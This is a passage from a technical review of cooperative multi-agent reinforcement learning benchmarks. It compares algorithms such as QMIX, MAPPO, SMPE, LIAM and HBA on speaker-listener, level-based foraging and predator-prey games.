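ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 53.5) / (9 × 80) ≈ 0.55

This correlation was calculated from the scores in Papoudakis and colleagues' paper, which doesn't report it. QMIX has the largest difference in rank between the two environments, placing third on speaker-listener and eighth on foraging. That difference contributes 25 of the 53.5 points in the sum of squared rank differences. Without QMIX, the correlation is about 0.78.

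A correlation of 0.55 is weak evidence with so few algorithms. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about one time in eight.

Much of the agreement may also come from the training budgets. COMA is last on both tasks, and the other four on-policy algorithms beat nearly all the off-policy ones on both. But among those four on-policy algorithms, the correlation between the two tasks is close to zero. The four off-policy algorithms finish in reverse order on the two tasks, although their foraging scores are too close together for that order to mean much.

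The correlation also depends on how the researchers trained and scored the teams. It rises to about 0.70 if the score is the average return over all of training, which favors fast learning. This is mainly because QMIX learns speaker-listener slowly and drops from third place to sixth.

Parameter sharing has a larger effect on the results. In the main results, all agents in a team share one network, which receives each agent's identity as an extra input so they can still behave differently. Papoudakis and colleagues also trained teams in which each agent had its own network. Without sharing, MAPPO's score on speaker-listener fell to −14.35 and IA2C's to −17.08, while QMIX's stayed at −11.59 and ranked first. QMIX ranked last on the foraging task, and the correlation between the rankings on the two tasks was −0.19.

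The published scores without parameter sharing contain an error, because VDN's average over training on the foraging task (0.18) is higher than its maximum (0.11). Ranking the algorithms by average instead of maximum gives a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation is weak with either ranking, so training without parameter sharing can largely remove the link between success on one game and success on the other.

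### Centralised training and the learning of a code

A centralised critic can account for the listener's starting distance from the goal, which the speaker can't see. This removes a lot of noise, because the squared starting distance has a standard deviation of about 1.1, while a perfect code saves only 0.44 per step compared with waiting at the centre of the landmarks.

MAPPO scored 2.4 points higher than IPPO, and MAA2C scored 1.9 points higher than IA2C. All four trained for 20 million steps, so differences in training budget can't explain the advantage of a centralised critic.

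The off-policy algorithms show a similar pattern after two million training steps. IQL, which trains each agent separately, scored −18.36. VDN, which trains the agents' Q-values together, scored −15.95. QMIX, which also gives its mixing network the full state during training, scored −11.56, better than IA2C and IPPO did with ten times as many steps.

VDN may score lower partly because it must represent the team's value as the sum of one number from the speaker and one from the listener. That value depends on the listener's distance to the goal. Before the agents have learned a shared code, the speaker observes which landmark is the goal but not where it is, and the listener observes where the landmarks are but not which one is the goal. No sum of their separate estimates can express the distance. QMIX's mixing network can, because it receives both the goal's colour and the landmarks' positions.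 This fits Papoudakis and colleagues' view that the particle games mostly violate VDN's assumption that the team's value is such a sum.

The comparison between the off-policy algorithms isn't fully controlled, because QMIX's agents had memory in the particle games and those of VDN and IQL did not. However, the tuning covered networks with and without memory for every algorithm, and VDN and IQL did better on speaker-listener without it.

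A centralised critic is not enough. COMA had one, along with the larger budget, and still scored −30.40, compared with about −33.3 for a listener that never moved. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the low score to very high variance in COMA's estimate of how much each agent's action contributed, so its critic seems to have added noise to an already noisy task.

### Independent learners in foraging

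The advantage of a centralised critic disappears on the foraging task. IA2C scored 0.89 and MAA2C 0.87, while IPPO and MAPPO both scored 0.77. Each agent can see the whole grid, so a centralised critic adds no information about positions or levels, and the agents don't need a code to communicate. Walking to food and repeatedly trying to load it is often enough.

These comparisons again use equal budgets for each algorithm, so they are good evidence that foraging with full sight doesn't require centralised training. They don't show that independent learning works well in general, because IQL is also an independent learner and scored only 0.17 on the large grid, though it did much better on smaller ones. Something other than independence must explain the difference between IQL and IA2C on the large grid.

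The difference between IA2C and IPPO is harder to explain. For foraging, the tuning selected networks with memory for IA2C and MAA2C, and networks without memory for IPPO and MAPPO. But in the runs without parameter sharing, IPPO also had memory, and IA2C still scored higher, 0.74 to 0.62.

MADDPG did poorly on all seven foraging tasks. It was designed for continuous actions, so in games like these researchers have to approximate discrete choices with smooth ones. Papoudakis and colleagues believe this approximation biases learning. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the bias should also affect speaker-listener, where the actions are discrete too and MADDPG did much better.

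### Value decomposition on larger grids

VDN and QMIX score well on small foraging grids and badly on large ones. The table compares them with two independent learners on four tasks in which agents see the whole grid and are not forced to cooperate.

| Task | IA2C (20 million steps) | IQL (2 million) | VDN (2 million) | QMIX (2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10, three agents, three foods | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
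| 15×15, four agents, three foods | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 15×15, four agents, five foods | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 15×15, three agents, five foods | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Papoudakis and colleagues argue that value decomposition needs frequent rewards. They say this mainly about the warehouse game, where VDN and QMIX learned nothing, but it could also apply to foraging. When one agent loads a food, VDN's learning rule raises all the agents' estimates, which is the credit assignment problem described earlier. The resulting errors average out only over many rewards from many different situations. QMIX also has to learn how to combine the estimates, which requires even more data. The researchers note that this flexibility is a disadvantage in foraging, where a simple sum is good enough.

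But IQL doesn't split the team's value, and it also failed on the hardest of these tasks, where all four off-policy algorithms scored between 0.09 and 0.17. Splitting the value therefore can't be the only cause, and the shorter training may account for much of the failure.

IA2C's learning speed supports this. Its return on this task averaged 0.61 over training, with a maximum of 0.89. If the return rose in a straight line and then levelled off, IA2C took about 12.6 million steps to reach 0.89 and would have scored about 0.14 after two million, no better than the off-policy algorithms. The real curve was probably not straight, but IA2C clearly needed millions of steps to learn the task.

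Agents have to walk farther on the large grid, which may be a bigger problem than the less frequent rewards. Two random cells are about ten moves apart on the 15×15 grid with three agents and five foods, compared with fewer than seven on the 10×10 grid with three agents and three foods. If agents could lift every food alone, random play would produce a successful load about every 22 steps on the large grid and every 16 on the small one.

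Longer walks could be especially hard for the Q-learning methods. Each of their updates passes information about a reward back only one step, so an agent ten moves from a food item learns about it only after a chain of updates. The on-policy algorithms used rewards from five or ten steps in each update. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would also account for IQL's failure.

Value decomposition itself still seems to reduce performance. With four agents and three foods on the 15×15 grid, IQL scored 0.54, VDN 0.38 and QMIX 0.15, although all three had the same budget. The gap between IQL and QMIX is larger than their confidence intervals can explain. With five foods, however, the order changes and the differences are small.

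A small training budget seems to handicap these methods most when rewards are rare. On the StarCraft map MMM2, where rewards are frequent, VDN still averaged 18.49 after four million steps, while IA2C averaged 10.70 after 40 million.

The benchmark's results can't separate the causes further, because the off-policy algorithms differ from the others in training length, use of old experience and exploration. A simple test of training length would be to train QMIX for 20 million steps on the same foraging task. For the closest existing evidence, *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* trained every method for ten million steps. Two methods built on QMIX, EMC and MASER, still failed on all but the easiest of its six foraging tasks. More training alone is therefore not enough for methods of this type, although these tasks are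 harder than the benchmark's, and both methods cut their rate of random actions to 5% within the first 50,000 steps, so the extra training added little random exploration.

### SMPE

The same paper introduces SMPE, the method mentioned earlier in which each agent learns to reconstruct what its teammates see. SMPE builds on MAA2C, and its developers tested it on both speaker-listener and foraging. The reconstruction starts from a belief, a short list of numbers that the agent computes from its current observation. The agent's policy also receives the belief as an extra input.

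In foraging, agents also earn a bonus for having unfamiliar beliefs:

bonus = 0.1 / √n

Here n is the number of times the agent has had a similar belief. The agent earns 0.1 the first time and 0.01 the hundredth. An agent that reaches an unfamiliar situation also gives its teammates something new to predict, which makes their prediction task harder for a while. The developers therefore call the exploration adversarial.

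The SMPE paper reports six training runs for each method. On speaker-listener, it compares SMPE, without the bonus, to MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA and ATM, which gives agents a transformer-based memory. SMPE had the highest returns and learned an optimal policy, though the paper shows these results only as curves. MAPPO and MAA2C were already close to the best possible score in the 2021 benchmark, so SMPE's advantage on this task can only be in speed and reliability.

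SMPE's reconstruction task may be especially useful to a listener. The speaker sees the goal's colour, so a listener that learns to reconstruct the speaker's observation is learning what the messages mean. It can do this by comparing messages with colours directly, instead of relying on small differences in reward. This works only if the speaker's messages already depend on the colour.

In foraging, SMPE fully solved two tasks that a benchmark from earlier in 2025 had listed as open challenges. One had three agents and two foods on a 9×9 grid with a sight radius of 2, and the other used an 11×11 grid with a radius of 4. On the 11×11 grid, every other method scored zero, whether the sight radius was 2 or 4. These methods were MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA, ATM, EMC, MASER and EOI, which encourages agents to behave differently from one another.

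These tasks appear to use forced cooperation, although their names leave out the "coop" flag. In the paper's illustration of a task with a radius of 4, the food's level equals the sum of the players' levels, so all the players have to load it together. The scores of zero are also consistent with forced cooperation, because agents that could load some food alone would occasionally score by accident.

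By the earlier estimate, three agents playing at random with two foods would produce a joint load about once every 2.1 million steps on the 9×9 grid and once every 7.4 million on the 11×11 grid. A random team on the larger grid would receive a reward only once or twice in a run of ten million steps.

This is why SMPE fails without the bonus. Teams also did worse when the bonus was for unfamiliar observations instead of unfamiliar beliefs. SMPE also works without MAA2C. A version built on MAPPO almost perfectly solved the 9×9 task, on which MAPPO alone did very poorly.

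SMPE also trains fairly quickly. On a two-agent task, training took 1 hour and 13 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for MAA2C and more than a day for EMC and MASER.

These results make SMPE a good example of an algorithm that researchers can retrain on different games, but its developers adjusted it for each one. They used different sizes and weights for its networks, and they turned the bonus off for the particle games, so its success on speaker-listener comes from the beliefs alone.

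### Other recent methods

Several other recent methods are tested on foraging but not speaker-listener. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds messages to QMIX. Before training, a language model reads a description of the task and of each number in the observations. It then writes a program that determines what each agent sends to the others.

The researchers test how well agents can work out the full state from these messages. The language model revises the program twice, first to add information that agents are missing and then to help agents that have less information than their teammates. The language model is not needed during play.

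In five runs on each of two forced-cooperation tasks, the method learned faster and reached a higher success rate than ordinary QMIX and eight other communication methods.

This approach would probably make speaker-listener trivial, because a language model that knows what the numbers mean could immediately write one of the six perfect codes, though the listener would still have to learn what to do with the messages.

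Ge and colleagues changed how value decomposition combines the agents' estimates. Their method, CMQ, uses 16 learned "concepts", which are meant to represent different ways of cooperating and to make the team's decisions easier to interpret. CMQ had the highest returns in their task with three agents and three foods, based on five runs per method.

The methods compared with CMQ are all based on Q-learning or value decomposition, so the results don't show how CMQ compares with IA2C or MAA2C, the strongest algorithms on most of the benchmark's foraging tasks. On the benchmark's 10×10 task with the same number of agents and foods and the same view, VDN and QMIX already scored 0.90.

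Newer experiments with older algorithms confirm that two-agent foraging is now easy. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained teams five times per algorithm. With full sight, the average returns were 0.984 for MAPPO and 0.994 for IQL. With limited sight, MAPPO, IPPO and IQL all scored between 0.98 and 0.99. Differences this small are weak evidence of which algorithm is better, although teams with such similar scores can behave quite differently.

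### Which tasks are solved

| Task | Best results | State |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-listener | MAPPO −10.68, MAA2C −10.71 | Solved by simple methods with a centralised critic |
| Foraging, two agents, forced cooperation, 8×8 | 1.00 for several algorithms, including IQL | Solved by simple methods |
| Foraging, three agents and three foods, 10×10 | IA2C and MAA2C 1.00; 0.94 and 0.96 with a two-cell view | Solved with full sight, nearly solved with limited sight |
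| Foraging, four agents and three foods, 15×15 | MAA2C 1.00, IA2C 0.99 | Solved by simple methods |
| Foraging, five foods, 15×15 | MAA2C 0.95 with four agents, IA2C 0.89 with three | Nearly solved, but only with long training |
| Foraging, three agents and two foods, joint loading by all three | SMPE solves the 9×9 task with a radius of 2 and the 11×11 task with a radius of 4 | Solved by SMPE; the simple methods score zero on 11×11 |

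Even a perfect team might not earn all of the missing 0.11 on the 15×15 task with three agents, because it might sometimes run out of time to collect five foods spread over 225 cells. Nobody has published the best achievable score.

SMPE has learned forced cooperation with three agents, which no algorithm in the 2021 benchmark could do. It is still unclear whether it can do the same with larger teams, because the usual forced-cooperation rule doesn't always require every member to take part. Requiring four or five agents to load the same food together would be a much harder test. By the same estimate as before, four agents acting at random on an 11×11 grid with two foods would load one together about once every five billion steps.

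## One learner among fixed partners in cooperative, mixed and competitive games

The benchmark tested teams whose members had all learned together. In research on agent modelling, usually only one agent learns while the others follow fixed policies, and researchers measure how well the learner adapts to whichever partner it meets.

### The fixed-partner design

In this design, the training program picks the partner's policy at random for each episode, and the learner does not observe which one was picked. The policies never change, so the learner faces a single-agent problem with one hidden fact, the partner's policy. Papoudakis and colleagues point out in their agent-modelling paper that each partner policy in effect defines a different task. Methods that help a single agent adapt to new tasks can therefore be used here.

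*Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) includes a very small example of the design, in which the learner plays 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move.

With the payoffs given earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), an agent that knew which partner it faced would average 51. It would earn 25 against the defector by always defecting, and 77 against tit-for-tat by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. An agent that always defects averages 27, and one that always cooperates averages 37.5. An agent that doesn't know its partner at the start can still average 50.5, because the partner's first move reveals which one it is.

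In larger games, a single move reveals much less, and the learner may not even be able to see its partner.

### Why use one game of each reward type

A learner needs to know different things about other agents in different games. In double speaker-listener, it needs to know what the partner's messages mean and which messages the partner understands. In foraging, it needs to know whether the partner will come to a heavy food. In a chase, the prey needs to know which predators are after it. A method could predict one of these things well and be useless for the others, so researchers who claim that a method works for any kind of interaction want to test it in a cooperative, a mixed and a competitive game.

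The reward types matter less when the partners are fixed than when every agent learns. A fixed partner doesn't respond to its rewards, so they affect the learner only through the policy that the researchers chose for that partner. For example, a foraging partner programmed to walk to the closest food will do so whether or not the agents share their rewards. The mixed-motive game therefore tests whether the learner can predict its partner's behavior and take advantage of it, rather than whether two agents with conflicting interests can learn to cooperate.

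### The three games

The main example of this approach is LIAM (local information agent modelling), the method that Papoudakis and colleagues introduced in their agent-modelling paper. They tested it on these games:

| | Double speaker-listener | Level-based foraging | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Cooperative | Mixed | Competitive |
| The learner | One of two agents that move and speak | One of two agents collecting four foods on a 20×20 grid | The prey |
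| Fixed partners | The other agent | The other agent | Three predators |
| What the learner sees | The landmarks, the partner and its colour, and its latest message, but not the learner's own colour | Four cells in each direction | Predators and obstacles within a limited range |
| What the partners see | The learner's colour, but not their own | The whole grid | Everything |
| The learner's reward | Minus the average distance of the two agents from their landmarks | Its own share of the food | 1 if exactly one predator catches it, −1 if two or more do |
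| Training steps | 40 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Predator-prey comes from the same family of particle games as speaker-listener. The four agents move around two large obstacles for 50 steps. The predators lose 1 if only one of them catches the prey and gain 1 if at least two do, and the prey's rewards are the reverse.

The prey therefore does best by staying in contact with one predator while keeping away from the other two, so simply running away is a poor strategy. Another game with the same name has different incentives. In *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the prey loses 10 points when a predator hits it and gains 3 when predators collide with each other, so it should flee and try to make its pursuers collide.

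Each of the LIAM games has ten fixed policies for the partners, and the researchers made them in different ways:

- **Double speaker-listener:** Each policy combines a hand-written code for messages with a trained policy for moving. The researchers trained five pairs of agents with MADDPG to move according to each other's messages, which gave them ten movement policies.
- **Foraging:** Four policies are simple rules, such as going to the closest food or to the closest food that the agent can lift. Three others come from training with IA2C and three from training with MADDPG.
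- **Predator-prey:** Each policy is a random combination of three predators from a pool of four simple rules and six trained policies.

Under two of the predator rules, a predator chases only other predators. It doesn't try to catch the prey, so some opponents in the competitive game hardly compete.

### How LIAM works

LIAM uses information about the partner during training, but afterwards the learner has only its own observations and actions. The method has an encoder, a decoder and a policy.

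1. At each step, the encoder receives the learner's current observation and its previous action. It is a recurrent network, so it also keeps a memory of earlier steps. It outputs a list of numbers, z, that summarises the episode so far.
2. The policy receives z together with the current observation and chooses an action.
3. The decoder receives only z, and predicts what the partner is observing and doing at that moment.
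4. The training program compares these predictions with the truth and adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the errors smaller.
5. After training, the researchers discard the decoder. The learner keeps the encoder and the policy.

For an episode of H steps, the encoder and decoder minimise

L = (1/H) Σₜ [ (ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p(aₜ | zₜ) ]

Here oₜ is the partner's observation, ôₜ is the decoder's prediction of it, and p(aₜ | zₜ) is the probability the decoder gave to the action the partner took. The first term penalises errors in predicting this observation, and the second is small when p(aₜ | zₜ) is high.

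The policy trains at the same time with A2C, the algorithm behind IA2C, but the A2C loss doesn't update the encoder. z therefore encodes whatever helps predict the partner, whether or not it helps the learner earn rewards. SMPE, described earlier, also has agents reconstruct what others see, but it filters out details that don't help with rewards, and all of its agents learn.

LIAM can work only if the partner's actions affect what the learner observes. Otherwise, the encoder can learn at most an average over all the partners.

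### The methods used for comparison

Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with five other methods, all trained with A2C.

| Method | How it handles the partner | Information about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| FIAM, the upper baseline | Like LIAM, but the encoder receives the partner's own observations and actions | Needed during training and afterwards |
| NAM, the lower baseline | No explicit model, but the policy has a memory | None |
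| VariBad | Predicts the learner's own next observation and reward | None |
| CBAM | Guesses which of the ten policies the partner is following | The right answer, during training |
| CARL | Learns to match the learner's history with the partner's history from the same episode | Observations and actions, during training |

NAM is a fair lower baseline because it has a memory and can learn to recognise partners if doing so earns more reward. Any advantage of LIAM over NAM must therefore come from the extra training signal and not just from memory.

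FIAM's results are harder to interpret because the partners in foraging and predator-prey see everything, so a learner that receives their observations does too. The gap between NAM and FIAM in these games therefore reflects both the benefit of knowing about the partner and the benefit of seeing everything.

### What the learner achieved

LIAM's returns were closer to FIAM's than to NAM's in all three games, and higher than those of VariBad, CBAM and CARL. Papoudakis and colleagues averaged the returns over five training runs per method and published them as curves, without a table of values.

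The researchers tuned LIAM's settings on double speaker-listener and reused them for the other games, except for the weight that encourages exploration, which they lowered for foraging. In the benchmark, each algorithm was tuned separately for every environment. LIAM's results are therefore good evidence that it can be retrained on different games with little adjustment.

Every evaluation used the same ten partner policies as training, although starting positions, colours and food levels changed between episodes. The results therefore show that the learner can cope with the partners it trained with.

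It is less clear that LIAM succeeded in foraging by modelling the partner. The partner sees the whole grid, so an encoder that learns to reproduce the partner's observation also learns to estimate where all the food is. A learner with a view of four cells could benefit from that information even if its partner were irrelevant. The same is true of the predators' positions. The researchers tested LIAM without the observation target and without the action target, but only in double speaker-listener, so the results can't separate the two benefits in the other games.

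### When knowing the partner's identity is enough

CBAM came close to LIAM in double speaker-listener but not in the other games. In double speaker-listener, the partner's identity and the current observation together contain almost everything the learner needs. Each partner has a fixed code, and the learner sees the partner's latest message. If it also knows which of the ten partners it has met, it can work out its own colour and which messages will send the partner to the right landmark.

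In foraging, a learner that knows its partner always goes to the closest food still doesn't know where the partner or that food is. The partner's identity is also harder to guess. When the closest food is light enough for the partner to lift, a partner that goes to the closest food behaves exactly like one that goes to the closest food it can lift. The learner also rarely sees its partner, which is within four cells in each direction only about 16% of the time if both are at random positions on the 20×20 grid. Papoudakis and colleagues report that CBAM's classifier could not distinguish the partners in foraging or predator-prey. LIAM also predicted the partner's actions less accurately in these games than in double speaker-listener.

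The researchers then combined each of the ten message codes with each of the ten movement policies to make 100 partners for double speaker-listener. LIAM's lead over CBAM grew considerably with these partners. They explain that CBAM would need a very flexible policy to handle 100 identities, whereas LIAM's encoding represents the message and the partner's observation more directly.

Another reason may be that the experiment changed the amount of available information as well as the number of partners. In the original set, each movement policy came with one message code, so a learner that recognised how its partner moved could also interpret its messages. With all 100 combinations, the partner's movements should reveal little or nothing about its message code. The classifier then can't reliably identify the partner, however long it observes. LIAM's learner can't be certain of its own colour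 either, unless a symbol means the same thing in every code.

### How the learner finds out its own colour

With the original ten partners, LIAM identified the learner's colour with more than 90% accuracy after 10 steps, compared with one third for random guessing.

The encoder learns to do this because the decoder is trained to reproduce the partner's observation, which includes the learner's colour. The decoder can reproduce it only if z contains that colour. At the start of an episode, z contains no evidence about the colour, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 1/3 for each colour. In the episode that Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate, the decoder does start with values of about 0.3.

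As described earlier, the partner's reactions can reveal which code it uses. Suppose there are only two possible partners, P and Q, and the current partner is blue:

| | Partner P | Partner Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sends A when the learner is | Red | Green |
| Goes to the blue landmark when it receives | D | E |

The learner receives A, which could mean red or green, and sends D. If the partner heads for the blue landmark, the partner is probably P, so the learner is red. If the partner goes elsewhere, it is probably Q, so the learner is green.

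In the illustrated episode, the learner is red and its partner is blue. By step 7 the decoder wrongly favours blue as the learner's colour, and the learner is heading for the blue landmark. The learner tries several messages. After step 10 the partner's reactions have corrected the mistake, and the learner turns towards the red landmark.

For this process, the encoder needs both what the learner sent and what the partner did next. Removing either the actions or the observations from the encoder's input lowered returns significantly. Returns also fell when the decoder predicted only the partner's observations or only its actions, and they were lowest when it predicted only the learner's own next observation and action. The predictions therefore have to be about the partner in this game, and memory with just any extra prediction task is not enough.

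### The 2020 precursor

Papoudakis and Albrecht had tried a similar approach in 2020 with two methods, OMDDPG and SMA2C. Both use a variational autoencoder, an encoder-decoder that encodes each input as a probability distribution, which training keeps close to a standard one. OMDDPG needs the partner's observations and actions at all times, while SMA2C, the forerunner of LIAM, needs them only during training.

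The study tested the methods on speaker-listener, double speaker-listener, predator-prey and a game in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, but not on foraging. Each game had five partner policies for training and five others for testing, so the learner was tested with unfamiliar partners, unlike in the LIAM experiments.

With familiar partners, OMDDPG had higher returns than SMA2C in all four games. But the encodings with the most information about who the partner was came from an older method by Aditya Grover and colleagues, which is designed to separate partners in its encodings. In double speaker-listener, the estimated information about the partner's identity at the last step was 1.20 for the older method, 0.86 for OMDDPG and 0.70 for SMA2C, out of a possible 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5, for five partners). An encoding can thus be better at identifying partners without helping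 the learner get higher returns.

SMA2C's encoder also receives the learner's rewards, which is a problem in speaker-listener because a listener can usually work out the goal from a single reward, without understanding the speaker. When Papoudakis and Albrecht removed the reward and the end-of-episode signal, returns with familiar partners hardly changed, but returns with unfamiliar partners fell in both speaker games. This drop is consistent with the learner having used its rewards to make up for messages it couldn't understand.

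LIAM leaves out the reward and the variational part. In the later study, a variational version of LIAM did worse than LIAM itself on double speaker-listener. Its training kept each encoding close to the one from the previous step, and Papoudakis and colleagues believe this restriction made the encodings less informative.

### Later papers and their labels

Several later papers use the fixed-partner design with some of the same games, but they classify foraging differently. Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024) introduce OMG in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, which predicts where an opponent is trying to go instead of its next action. They list foraging as competitive. Ma and colleagues call it cooperative because they score the total reward of both agents, although each agent's reward depends on its own contribution. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) call it mixed in *TransAM*, as the LIAM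 paper does.

A different set of rules can justify a different label, as in the competitive foraging game without levels that Petran and Edelkamp use.

| Paper | Cooperative | Mixed | Competitive | Does the order of methods hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Double speaker-listener | Foraging | Predator-prey | LIAM leads the methods without full information throughout, but CBAM is close only in double speaker-listener |
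| Ma and colleagues | Foraging | StarCraft with one hostile teammate | Predator-prey | Yes |
| Wallace and colleagues | Cooperative navigation and Overcooked | Foraging | Predator-prey | Only near the top |
| *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | None | Foraging | Predator-prey, poker and football | Only near the top |

The labels for poker and football follow from their rewards.

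### Does the order of methods hold?

Ma and colleagues have the most consistent results. Their method, CLAM, uses only the learner's own observations, even during training. It takes two excerpts from each episode, hides parts of one, and learns to give the two similar encodings and excerpts from different episodes different ones. CLAM came first in foraging, predator-prey and two StarCraft scenarios, followed each time by the older agent-modelling method LIAM and ordinary PPO. It improved on PPO by at least 28%, and its StarCraft win rates were about three times PPO's.

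CARL also learns by comparing episodes, but it did worse than LIAM in the original study. CLAM's success therefore probably depends on its other details, including a transformer (a network that can weigh all earlier steps of the episode at once) and the partly hidden excerpts.

Wallace and colleagues also use a transformer in their method, TransAM. TransAM and LIAM both performed about as well as an "oracle" that receives the other agents' observations and actions. The ranking of the lower-performing methods varied by environment. CAIL, which learns to imitate the other agents' policies, did well in cooperative navigation and in Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, but poorly in predator-prey and foraging.

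Their results also show that accurate predictions don't guarantee high returns. PEL, which combines imitation with a comparison of different partners, predicted actions at least as accurately as TransAM in three of the four games but had the lowest returns in most of them. In cooperative navigation, a simplified TransAM that averaged its encodings over time correctly predicted 62% of the other agents' actions, compared with 86% for the full version. Its return was about 1% lower, at −49.37 compared with −48.76.

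*Generalized Intention Modeling* provides the strongest evidence that the order depends on the game. Its method, MIX, has four encoders that predict the partner's actions, the partner's observations, future states of the game and the learner's future rewards. MIX learns how much weight to give each encoder and, unlike LIAM, adjusts these weights to improve the learner's returns.

MIX was at or near the top in every game, but the ranking of the other methods varied between games. LIAM did well in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, but did poorly in predator-prey and foraging. OMG matched MIX in foraging when the partners were not very diverse, but in one version of predator-prey it did worse than PPO without agent modelling. The gaps between methods generally widened as the partners became more diverse.

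When the researchers gave the policy one of the four encodings at a time, predictions of future rewards worked best in predator-prey and foraging but poorly in poker. In poker, the most useful predictions were of future states and of the opponent's observations, which include its hidden card. Each encoding did poorly in at least one game.

LIAM's results may be weaker in this version of foraging because the learner sees the whole 9×9 grid. The partner sees nothing that the learner can't, so predicting the partner's observation adds no information about the food. In the original 20×20 game, the same prediction could reveal what is in the cells hidden from the learner. A full view can't explain LIAM's weaker results in predator-prey, where the prey's view is still limited. Other differences between the studies, such as the partners and the use of PPO instead of A2C, may have contributed.

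The reward type is therefore a poor guide to which method will do best. Poker and predator-prey are both competitive, yet LIAM did well in one and poorly in the other. Performance seems to depend more on what the learner can't see and whether the method's predictions help supply that information.

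## Meeting partners that were not in training

In most of the fixed-partner experiments, the learner faced the same partners in testing as in training. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy designed foraging for a harder test, called ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with teammates it has never met. To test a related problem, zero-shot coordination, researchers pair agents from separate training runs and measure the cross-play return without letting them practise together.

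### Guessing the partner's type

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's agent, called HBA (Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination), starts with a list of hypotheses about its partner, called types. Each type is a complete rule for behaviour, such as "go to the closest food". After every step, HBA updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

Pr(type | actions so far) ∝ P(type) × Πₜ Pr(actionₜ | type)

P(type) is the initial belief, which was equal for all types in the foraging experiments. The product covers all the partner's actions so far.

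Suppose HBA considers two types equally likely. The first goes to the closest food and would now move north or east with equal probability. The second goes to the closest food it can lift and would certainly move north. If the partner moves north, the probability of the second type rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After another step like this, it rises to 4/5.

HBA then simulates future steps, weighting each type's predicted moves by the type's probability, and picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward. A rule like "go to the closest food" also predicts what the partner will do in situations HBA has not encountered.

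The product permanently reduces a type's probability to zero if the partner once does something that type would never do, even if the partner later switches to that type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore also tested a version that replaces the product with a weighted sum over roughly the last ten steps. On an 8×8 grid with one partner that changed its rule every 10 to 20 steps, this version was as efficient as an agent that always knew the partner's current rule.

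The main test used a 10×10 grid with three players and eight foods. The two partners followed one of four rules with a limited sight radius, or learned during the game. Each partner also had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning it changed its type at random every 10 to 30 steps. HBA's hypotheses were the same four rules with unlimited sight, so none of them exactly matched a partner.

The researchers ran 1,000 games and counted any that lasted 1,000 steps as failures. They compared HBA with three older learning algorithms. JAL records how often each player takes each action in each state, CJAL does the same but takes its own action into account, and WoLF-PHC adjusts its own policy directly. Six people also played all 1,000 games, spread over seven days.

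| Player | Games completed |
|---|---|
| Each of the six humans | 100% |
| HBA | 83% |
| CJAL | 74.9% |
| WoLF-PHC | 74.4% |
| JAL | 73.4% |

In the games it completed, HBA earned more than twice as much per step as the other algorithms, and more than three times as much with the weighted sum. JAL and CJAL were probably at a disadvantage because they learn separately about each state, and the same arrangement of players and food rarely occurs twice.

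The experiment shows that HBA can cope with partners that roughly fit its hypotheses, but it provides little evidence about how HBA handles partners that behave completely differently. On a 10×10 grid, a partner with a sight radius of 9 sees nearly the whole grid, so HBA's version of its rule was almost right. The partners that learned also ended up behaving much like two of the four rules.

The humans were also more efficient than a version of HBA that knew its partners' true types, so better guesses about the partners would not have closed the gap. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that the humans were better at planning ahead.

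### Larger teams and better training partners

HBA relies on types that a person has written down. Later methods learn to recognise partners from experience, so their success depends on which partners they train with.

Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, study teams whose members come and go during an episode. Their method, GPL, summarises each teammate's behaviour as a list of numbers and uses it to predict the teammate's next action. It also estimates the learner's return for a joint action as a sum of terms for single agents and for pairs:

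Q(a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

The learner weights the single-agent and pair values by the predicted probabilities of its teammates' actions, then picks its own best action. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions, but GPL needs only 30 single-agent values and 360 pair values. GPL also works with team sizes that were not in training, because its graph neural network applies the same calculation to every agent and every pair.

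The foraging test used an 8×8 grid with full sight, levels from 1 to 3 and a limit of 50 steps. Teams had up to three agents in training and up to five in testing. Each agent that helped to load a food item received a reward equal to the item's full level.

| Method | Average return in larger teams |
|---|---|
| GPL, two versions | 2.40 ± 0.16 and 2.32 ± 0.22 |
| Graph network without predictions of teammates' actions | 2.07 ± 0.13 |
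| Graph network with the predictions as an extra input | 1.80 ± 0.11 |
| Q-learning without a graph network | 1.41 ± 0.14 |
| One agent from a team trained with MADDPG | 0.91 ± 0.10 |

The graph network accounts for most of the gain over ordinary Q-learning. Predictions of teammates' actions helped only when GPL used them to weight its estimates. Using them as an extra input seems to have made the results worse.

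The MADDPG agent did better with the teammates it had trained with than with these partners. But MADDPG also does poorly in foraging when the whole team trains together, so unfamiliar partners don't fully explain its low score. The teammates' types came from the same pool in training and testing, so the experiment tests larger teams and new combinations of types, but not new types.

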